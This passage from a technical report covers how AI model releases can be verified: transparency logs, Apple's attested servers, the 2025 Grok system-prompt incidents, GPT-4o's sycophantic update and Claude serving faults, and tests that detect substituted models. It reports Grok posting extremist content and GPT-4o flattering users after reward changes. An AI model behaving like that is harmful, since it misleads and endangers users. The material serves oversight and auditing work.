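Even an unaltered entry may name the wrong person. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* warns that Git controls who may upload a commit but does not check the author's name on it. Authors can prove that a commit is theirs by signing it with their key. Smith's *GitHub Ties Every Commit to the Account That Pushed It* (2026) describes another remedy, which GitHub began testing in a limited trial in October 2026. For business customers in the trial, GitHub records the account that uploaded each commit, and these customers can block uploads whose stated committer does not match that account. If an intruder uses a stolen account, GitHub will record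 the account's owner, not the intruder.

Companies can make logs harder to alter by immediately copying each line to a separate server. They can also add to each line a digest of the previous line. If an intruder then changes line 500, every later digest is wrong. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute those digests so that the altered log looks correct. To detect this, somebody outside the company must have saved a recent digest.

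### How a hash tree reveals changes

To confirm one entry in a simple chain of digests, an outsider may have to process every entry after it. For a million entries, the digests alone take up 32 MB. Transparency logs avoid this by using a Merkle tree, like the one Sentry builds from weights. The tree combines the digests in pairs until only one, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries.

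In a log with eight entries, where H(3–4) means the digest that covers entries 3 and 4, the tree looks like this:

```
root = H(1–8)
  H(1–4)
    H(1–2)   entry 1, entry 2
    H(3–4)   entry 3, entry 4
  H(5–8)
    H(5–6)   entry 5, entry 6
    H(7–8)   entry 7, entry 8
```

Suppose entry 3 records the digest of a new model package. A user who has the package and the signed root wants to confirm that the log contains this release. The operator sends three digests: the one for entry 4, H(1–2) and H(5–8). The user computes the digest of entry 3 and combines it with the others:

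```
entry 3 with entry 4    gives  H(3–4)
H(1–2) with H(3–4)      gives  H(1–4)
H(1–4) with H(5–8)      gives  the root
```

If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. This is an inclusion proof. The operator cannot forge one for a missing entry, because it would have to find different data with the same digest.

An inclusion proof needs one digest for each step up the tree, and each step doubles the number of entries covered. Twenty steps cover 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of one million entries takes about 20 digests of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million entries adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

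An auditor also needs to know that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends H(1–4), H(5–6) and H(7–8), and the auditor computes both roots:

```
old root:  H(1–4) with H(5–6)
new root:  H(1–4) with [H(5–6) with H(7–8)]
```

If both results match the signed roots, the first six entries are the same in both logs. If the operator had altered or deleted entry 3, H(1–4) would be different, and no single value could produce both roots. This is a consistency proof, and it needs at most about 21 digests for a log of a million entries.

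### Why the log needs witnesses

These proofs do not stop the operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show one user a log that includes a harmful release and everybody else a log without it. Both logs would pass all the checks above, and people would discover the deception only if those who had seen different logs compared their roots.

A witness is an independent organisation that makes this comparison routinely. It keeps a record of the last root it signed. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs the new root if the proof is valid. Users' software accepts a root only if enough witnesses have signed it.

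Suppose a log has five witnesses and users require three signatures. To maintain two conflicting logs, the operator needs three signatures for each, or six in total. At least one of the five witnesses must then sign both, and an honest witness would refuse. If users required only two signatures, the operator could send one log to two witnesses and the other to two different witnesses, and no witness would notice.

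Requiring four signatures gives more protection, because at least three witnesses would have to cooperate with the operator. But two witnesses that are offline at the same time can then hold up every new release.

Witnesses check that the log has only grown, but they don't judge its entries. The publisher or outside researchers have to read new entries and look for releases that should not be there. Publishers who sign through Sigstore's log have to do the same.

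### What such a log could have shown at Hugging Face

If Hugging Face had entered the digest of every new model version in a witnessed log before July, investigators could have started from the last root that the witnesses signed before the break-in and compared each model on the servers with its entry. A file that differed from its last entry would have pointed to tampering. If a model had a new entry from the days of the break-in, investigators could have asked its owner whether the change was genuine.

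With one entry for each of the roughly 3.3 million public model repositories that Düzgün counted, an inclusion proof would have needed only 22 digests, or 704 bytes. Most of the work would have been reading and hashing all the model files.

The owners would still have mattered, because an agent with a stolen user credential could have uploaded a new version in the normal way, and the hub would have logged it. A log started after the break-in would not have helped investigate it, because the first entries would have recorded whatever was on the servers at the time, including any files the intruder had already altered.

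### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses a public log to decide which servers may receive a user's data. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) runs AI requests that are too demanding for the user's phone or computer. Apple committed to publish measurements, or digests, of "all code running on PCC" in an append-only log, according to the announcement as quoted on ComputerBase. It also promised to publish the software so that researchers could inspect it.

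A request goes through these steps:

1. Apple enters the measurements of a new software release in the log.
2. A server starts that release, and its hardware signs a statement of what it is running.
3. The user's device checks the statement and looks for the same measurements in the log.
4. If it finds them, the device encrypts the request for that server. Otherwise it sends nothing.

Apple calls this an "enforceable guarantee" in the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, because the device enforces it and the user does not have to trust a promise about the data centre. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) describes the same combination of hardware attestation and public software records, and a way to authorise requests anonymously.

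If an intruder changes one of Apple's server programs to copy users' requests, the altered program has a different digest, which is not in the log, so devices refuse to use the server. An intruder who could also add entries to the log could get past this check, but only by leaving a public record of the altered software. At Hugging Face, by contrast, investigators had to search for changes after the break-in.

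Because the hardware's statement covers only the software the server started, Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any way to widen staff access to a running server, such as loading more software. It also requires that attackers be unable to target particular users. Otherwise an attacker could send only one person's requests to a compromised server, which would be much harder to detect than a broad attack.

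Researchers can check Apple's log themselves. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) lists tools for inspecting releases, verifying that the log is consistent and running a release on a Mac. The copy of the contents of Apple's guide that ConductAtlas stored in August 2026 still included a chapter on inspecting releases in the log. If Apple showed a second log to only a few devices, researchers would also need to know which root those devices had received to expose it.

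### Whether the log covers model weights

Apple's commitment refers to code and software images and does not mention model weights, so some changes to weights may not appear in the log. PCC is meant to keep users' data private, which depends mostly on the code because the code controls where the data goes. If the log leaves out the weights, Apple could replace a model with one that gives worse answers, and the user's device would still accept the server.

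Adding the weights would be technically simple. Even a company that keeps its weights secret could do this, because it can log a digest without publishing the file. Outsiders would then see when the model changed and could confirm that two servers run the same version. They could not examine the model or judge the size of the change.

Google and Meta have built systems comparable to Apple's. Google keeps a public log of the system software for its Pixel phones, so owners can check whether their phone runs an official release. In Google's Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, the user's device verifies a server before sending it data. In Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, announced in April 2025, the user's device compares a server's measurements with a ledger that a third party keeps, which makes it harder for Meta to alter the record alone. Both services, like Apple's,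 exist mainly to protect users' data, not to document changes in a model's behaviour.

### A log does not prevent a bad release

If Apple releases harmful software, deliberately or by mistake, and enters it in the log, devices will accept it, because they check only that the release is logged. Mir2k could have logged its harmful files just as it could have signed them.

The log makes it hard for a publisher to deny a release later or quietly remove it from the record. This may deter a company that expects researchers to examine its releases, but it offers little protection if nobody does. Even if researchers do examine a new release but take two days to find a fault, users' devices may send data to the faulty servers during that time.

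## An unauthorised change to a chatbot's instructions: Grok in 2025

An employee with the right access can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model's weights, by editing the system prompt that the model reads before each conversation. According to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, this happened twice in 2025 to its chatbot Grok, which answers questions on its own website and replies to posts on the social network X. A third incident followed an update to the code around the model.

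### What changed in February, May and July

In February 2025 X users discovered that Grok 3's system prompt told the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat credited the screenshots to the user Wyatt Walls. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. TechCrunch (2025) reproduced the behaviour once but found it gone by the morning of Sunday 23 February. The reports don't give the date the line was added, but xAI had released Grok 3 only the week before, so the line was public for about a week at most.

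The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and journalists and other users posted screenshots. The replies continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

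VentureBeat, which printed the statement, noted that xAI had not named anyone or explained exactly what had changed or how it got past review. Grok's replies attributed the change to a "rogue employee", but they are not evidence, because the model has no access to xAI's internal records unless somebody provides it, and by then it could find news of the incident on X. It is also unclear whether the employee in February had bypassed the same review process or xAI introduced that process afterwards.

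At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI released a code update that unexpectedly put a set of discarded instructions back into the text Grok read. Grok then praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In an explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI said that it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and that the update was live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot. By that account, xAI disabled the bot at about 3 p.m., at least three hours after noticing the problem.

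xAI's engineers then searched for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing whether the behaviour changes. One of the lines they blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which made it echo extremist posts. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. It did not call this update unauthorised or say who had reviewed it, so the update may have had every approval and still been faulty, like the GPT-4o and Claude updates of the same year.

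### Why a check on the weights would have passed

If xAI's explanations are right, the weight files were identical before and after each change. Their digests would have matched and any signature would still have been valid. Other digests would have differed:

| What the operator hashes | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Same | Same | Same |
| Stored system prompt | Different | Different | Possibly the same |
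| Serving code | Probably the same | Probably the same | Different |
| Complete instructions, as the model reads them | Different | Different | Different |

In July, a new digest for the serving code would not have alarmed anybody, because xAI was deliberately releasing new code. A digest of the assembled instructions, as in the last row, would have been more useful. xAI writes its prompts as templates, which software fills in and joins together. Before each release, engineers can assemble the instructions for a fixed test conversation with a fixed date and hash the result. If the digest changes when nobody meant to change the instructions, they can compare the old and new text to see which lines were added. A stored copy of the earlier text would also have shortened the search on 8 July.

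Changes to filters and settings also need to be checked and recorded. In its risk framework, xAI (2025) lists system prompts among its safeguards, along with filters that examine users' requests and the model's answers. Loosening a filter can let harmful answers through even if the model and its prompt are unchanged.

A server setting can even change how software behaves on the user's own computer. In July 2026 researchers found that Grok Build, xAI's coding tool, was uploading users' entire code repositories. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that xAI stopped this with a server setting, `disable_codebase_upload`, and could in theory turn the uploads on again without updating the program. Huxiu also reports that the published code blocks uploads with a fixed error, which a server setting alone should not be able to undo. But where a server setting does control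 such a feature, checking the program's digest will not reveal that the operator has switched it on.

The weights may still have contributed to what happened in July. Ian Bicking, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, doubted that a new prompt could push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. If he is right, the prompt set off the behaviour, but xAI's training had left the model unusually susceptible to it. Operators therefore have to test the prompt and the weights together and identify the tested combination in the change record.

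### How two-person approval works

Under two-person approval, nobody can put a change live alone. For a system prompt it could work like this:

1. An employee proposes the change in Git, which shows exactly which lines it adds and removes.
2. An automated process assembles the complete instructions and tests the model with them.
3. A second employee reads the change and the test results, then signs a manifest with the digests of the weights, instructions, filters and settings.
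4. The serving software loads the new configuration only if two different people have signed the manifest.
5. The system adds the digests, both names, the test results and the time to the change record.

The May incident is a strong reason to include the fourth step. xAI already had a review process, but someone could change the live prompt without going through it. If the server rejects any change without two signatures, an employee would have to bypass that check as well as break a rule. The operator also has to require two people to approve changes to the check, or one administrator could turn it off.

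Because the signatures cover digests, an author who edits the prompt after approval needs a new approval.

Waiting for a second person's approval is a drawback when a harmful prompt is already live, especially at 3 a.m. An operator can let one person restore an earlier configuration from a short list that two people have already approved, as long as it removes versions with known flaws from the list.

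This procedure would have stopped the February change unless a second employee had agreed to it. It might not have stopped the July update, because a reviewer who saw only the altered code could easily have missed that it would bring back old instructions. The reviewer would have needed the assembled text from the second step to notice this. The procedure also does not help if the company's leadership wants the harmful instruction and two employees comply.

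### Extra review and round-the-clock monitoring

In its May statement, xAI promised "additional checks and measures" so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers 24 hours a day for problems that automated systems missed, and said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

xAI gave no details of the additional checks. On 21 July 2025 members of both houses of Congress asked for them in a letter, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). They also asked whether any test before the May and July updates had shown signs of antisemitism and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway. They set a deadline of 11 August, but xAI does not appear to have published a reply.

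The July incident was an early test of the monitoring, which performed poorly. The harmful update went live late in the evening, xAI says it noticed the problem the next morning, and Grok kept posting into the afternoon. According to the letter, Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

Around the start of 2026, Grok generated sexualised images of women and children at users' request. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) reported on 2 January that xAI had said nothing for days. This silence alone is weak evidence that xAI was not monitoring Grok, because a company can monitor its chatbot without talking to the press. But JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people without their consent after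 xAI restricted the feature in mid-January.

### How far the published prompts can be trusted

The GitHub repository has sometimes worked as xAI promised. In July 2025 xAI found that when a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it would search for what Musk had said on the subject. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from the model's "independent analysis". Willison could link to the commit and quote the new wording in *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*. He also noticed when xAI later added the words "even when asked" to a related instruction.

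The repository was much less useful for the MechaHitler incident a week earlier. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a new instruction, published by xAI over the 4 July weekend, to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison guessed on 10 July that this line was among the causes. Two days later xAI blamed other lines, including one about offending people that Willison found had never appeared in the published history, so anyone who relied on the repository would have studied the wrong instructions. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison described xAI's process for updating the repository as manual and urged the company to publish each prompt automatically when it goes live.

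xAI does not seem to have kept the repository current into 2026. In late October 2025 xAI's GitHub page gave 2 September as the date of its last update. In January 2026 *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* reported that the published safety instructions were two months old. At the end of May, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, put the last commit six months in the past. The last known update therefore dates from about November 2025, although xAI may have resumed since May.

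The repository is probably out of date, because xAI is unlikely to have left its prompts unchanged. By April 2026 *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of prompts gathered by outsiders, included one for Grok 4.2, while xAI's own list of its models in December 2025 had ended with Grok 4.1. In May 2025 *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the only major AI companies with public prompts, but in April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major laboratory that published them for its chat products.

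Even an up-to-date repository would not show that Grok was using the published text. An outsider can ask the chatbot to print its prompt, but the answer may be wrong. When users tried this in July 2025 with Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, it first seemed to refuse. Willison then learned that the website might be failing to display the prompt, and that the text one user obtained might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the model could have found by searching the web. He concluded that outsiders could not tell whether these explanations were right.

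The dates in a Git history do not prove when a prompt changed, because whoever makes a commit can choose its date. Willison openly used made-up commit dates when he turned Anthropic's published prompts into a Git repository, so that readers could browse the changes in order. To confirm which prompt was running, an outsider would need evidence from the server itself, such as the hardware attestations Apple uses for its code, extended to cover the prompt.

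The repository also leaves out much of what a change record should contain. It holds prompt templates, but not the filters, settings or code that assembles the final text. A published commit does not show which tests the new prompt passed or when it went live. In July 2026, xAI released the code and prompts of Grok Build in a separate repository as a single commit, so Willison could not see how they had developed.

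These gaps matter in court. Jess Asato, a British MP, is suing xAI over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok from about 11 January 2026. Her lawyers quote instructions saying that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". The quotations came from publicly posted instructions, according to AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk's xAI*. xAI had not filed a defence when JURIST reported on the case in July. The published text shows what xAI had written by about November, but only xAI's internal records could confirm that Grok was using the same text when it made the images two months later.

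### The case for and against publishing everything

Publishing prompts lets many more people look for bad instructions. After users found the February line, Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" and that he was glad xAI kept its prompts open. xAI had not yet put its prompts in a GitHub repository, but users could get the prompt from Grok because xAI had chosen not to protect it.

The main argument against publishing system prompts is that it helps people get round the safeguards. In its published safety instructions, xAI tells Grok to assume good intent, so a reader with bad intentions learns that an innocent pretext may work. Publishing that line also let journalists and Asato's lawyers criticise the policy. In its framework, xAI reserves the right to redact what it publishes to protect public safety, national security and its intellectual property. The framework lists several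 kinds of information that xAI may publish, such as benchmark results, but does not list system prompts.

Prompts can also have commercial value. OpenAI built ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students instead of giving them answers, largely by writing new instructions that a competitor could copy. But Willison obtained what he believes is the full text just by asking for it. Determined users can often extract a secret prompt, though secrecy may slow down casual ones.

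Businesses that build on a model have their own reason to want disclosure. In August 2025 Willison found signs that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt to GPT-5 even when developers supplied their own. If a supplier changes such a prompt without notice, a developer's earlier test results may no longer apply, and the developer has no way of knowing.

As with secret weights, a company could publish only the digest and date of every configuration and show the full text to auditors. xAI's framework already allows it to give unredacted documents to vetted testers and government agencies. A company using this method would have to add a secret random value to each prompt before hashing it, because otherwise people could guess a short change and confirm the guess by computing the digest. In the Grok case, outsiders would have known that the prompt changed in February, but they could not have read the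 line about Musk and Trump, and its removal would have depended on an auditor objecting to it.

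## Authorised updates that proved faulty: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each released updates that had gone through normal review but made their models worse. Unlike xAI after the Grok incidents in February and May, neither company blamed an employee for breaking the rules. Both explained publicly how the faults had got past their tests, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from those explanations.

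### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Engineers often test many small changes to training separately before combining them in one model. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

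OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked useful alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The invented scores below show how this can happen when training compares an honest answer with a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total with thumbs at 20% | Total with thumbs at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
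| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

At 20% the honest answer has the higher total, and at 40% the flattering one does, although the individual scores are the same.

### Why OpenAI released it

Most of the evidence before the release was favourable. The offline tests, which cover subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test). The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

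Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Its safety tests could block a release, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the measurements, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

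The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on such ratings will do well in a trial that counts them, however large the trial is.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. For part of that time, some users were still using the faulty model with a corrective prompt.

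OpenAI then changed its release policy. It said that problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release
- announce even small updates and list their known limitations

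OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The new policy gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI did not say how strong those doubts must be to stop a release.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a drop in the quality of answers from the company's Claude models in August and September 2025 to the systems that run those models. If that is right, a digest of the weights would have matched the recorded one throughout.

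| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | 4 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output | 25 August | Some to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; no share published | 2 September |
| A compiler fault spoiled the choice of words | 25 or 26 August | Some to Haiku 3.5, and possibly to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

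The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's first request went to the wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. Some users therefore had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

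The second fault sometimes gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and programs contained obvious errors.

The third fault had a longer history. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates according to their probabilities. On Google's TPU processors, some steps of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers. The steps could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from the list. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

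The workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). Whether the fault appeared depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. A note explaining why the workaround existed would not have helped, because the engineers knew its original purpose but not that it also masked this fault. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which had become fast enough to use.

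### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August. Before a full release, its engineers run benchmarks and safety tests, try the model by hand and give the update to a small group. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often reaches a correct final answer despite an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems.

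The overlap made diagnosis harder. Each fault had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to one cause. If engineers had undone the second fault's setting on 30 August, complaints about the first and third faults would have continued, and the engineers might have concluded that the setting was harmless. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change in load balancing, which looked routine. A change record therefore has to include routine changes.

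Anthropic promised tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that answer users. It also added a test for unexpected characters, which should detect a return of the second fault but would not detect a request sent to the wrong server.

### More faulty changes in 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again blames three overlapping changes, this time in the software between the user and the model:

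- On 4 March Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A fault deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had taken earlier steps. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
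- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the instruction on 20 April after a wider set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

The deletion fault had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, hid it during the investigation. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the fault when given all the related code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

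The service that developers connect to directly was unaffected, so a test that sent questions straight to the model would have found nothing wrong, even if Anthropic had run it continuously, as it had promised to in 2025. The company now plans to have more staff use the public version, test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and felt that Anthropic had dismissed their complaints for weeks.

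### Regression tests and staged release

A regression test uses a fixed set of prompts to check that a new version of a model still does what the old one did. Engineers run both versions on the prompts, score the answers and look for any that have become worse. The test is easy to repeat, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to include. For example, doubling the number of maths questions would not have helped OpenAI detect flattery.

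In a staged release, the operator gives the new version to a small share of traffic, compares the results with those of the old version, and increases the share if nothing looks wrong. This exposes the update to requests that the test writers did not anticipate. But the operator still has to recognise a bad answer, and conditions can change after the trial. Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests for more than three weeks before an unrelated change made it much worse.

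### How many prompts a comparison needs

Any model gives some bad answers, so a few more in the new version may be chance. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of prompts and the operator wants to detect a rise to 2%. The usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²
  = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001
  ≈ 2,300
```

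where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test will raise a false alarm in about one of every 20 comparisons between equally good versions. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will miss a real rise of this size one time in five. At these rates, 2,300 prompts would produce about 23 failures with the old version and 46 with the new one.

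Smaller rises in the failure rate take many more prompts to detect. If half of the requests that reach a wrong server fail visibly, a fault affecting 0.8% of traffic would raise the overall failure rate from 1% to about 1.4%, and the test would need roughly 12,000 prompts per version. With 16% of traffic affected, the rate would rise to almost 9%, and little more than 100 prompts would be enough.

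The formula assumes that the results are independent. Sticky routing breaks this assumption, because 2,300 requests from 50 users may show little more than which servers those 50 users reached. An operator that runs 100 tests at the 5% significance level should also expect about five false alarms, so it needs a stricter level or a second round of tests.

### Model equality testing

The comparison above requires somebody to decide which answers are failures. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) avoided this in *Model Equality Testing* by checking only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model. They wanted to find out whether companies that run other developers' models were secretly serving quantised copies to save money.

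The checker sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each an unfinished passage from Wikipedia, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. The checker then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which their tokens match. If the service runs the same model, its answers should resemble the trusted copy's answers as closely as answers from one source resemble each other.

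Suppose the trusted copy answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the service answers "the dog sat" and "the dog ran":

```
Average matches within the trusted answers:   2
Average matches within the service's answers: 2
Average matches between the two sets:         1.5
Distance = 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1
```

The distance between identical models is close to zero on average. To test whether a distance is larger than chance would produce, the checker can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two random groups and recompute the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the checker treats the models as different.

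With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected most replacements by a different model every time, but only about three-quarters of those between closely related Llama models. The test also detected changes in the Wikipedia answers after further training on computer code, so an update meant for one task can change a model's output on another.

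In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each serving one of four versions of Meta's Llama through one of nine providers. The test flagged 11 endpoints as different from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than $1. The researchers disclosed that one of them, Liang, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed.

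A service can produce different text without being worse. On a programming test, endpoints whose text differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. A customer who gets an alarm therefore still has to test the service on their own tasks.

### Ordinary variation between identical models

The simpler check of requiring answers to match exactly fails in practice, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always chooses the most probable token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two models run on a local machine with the same models at several providers, and the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts.

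Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* investigates why identical requests can produce different answers. In the passage Willison quotes, the main cause is the changing load on the server, which changes how many requests it processes together. This affects rounding, as in the recreated calibration files. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then diverges. In one experiment, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

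*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) allows for this variation by checking one token at a time. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the checker knows the seed, the value that determines those random numbers, it can repeat each choice with a trusted copy of the model. More than 98% of the tokens match exactly, and the rest are usually near-ties between candidates. A 4-bit copy produces more and larger mismatches, which were enough to distinguish it from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

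This method requires the model's weights, so only the company can use it on a secret model. The company could check randomly chosen answers from its own servers, which might reveal faults like those in Anthropic's token selection. Small changes can remain hidden if the company uses several types of processor, because normal variation is then greater.

### Watching a remote model for changes

Customers who cannot see a model's weights can check for changes by comparing a service's answers with its earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends only the letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return the log probabilities of the leading candidates for that token. These vary from request to request, so the method compares their averages over time. It detected changes as small as one step of further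 training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

The researchers watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They had no independent record of when the models changed. Two of the providers they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details, and two others did not reply. The researchers found no change at any of OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities.

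Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by looking for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie for the highest score. At temperature T, a token whose score is higher than another's by d is e^(d/T) times as likely to appear, so tied tokens each appear half the time. If T is 0.001 and an update raises one of the tied scores by 0.01, that token becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, which then almost never appears. The same update would not visibly change the output for a prompt with a clear winner.

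To find border inputs, the checker sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Later checks send five of these prompts three times each. Even if the model hasn't changed, a tied prompt has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same token all three times. This happens for all five prompts in about one in 1,000 checks.

The researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days, the minimum they counted. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Neither monitoring method shows whether a provider changed the weights, the prompt or the hardware.

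### Substituted models and providers that evade tests

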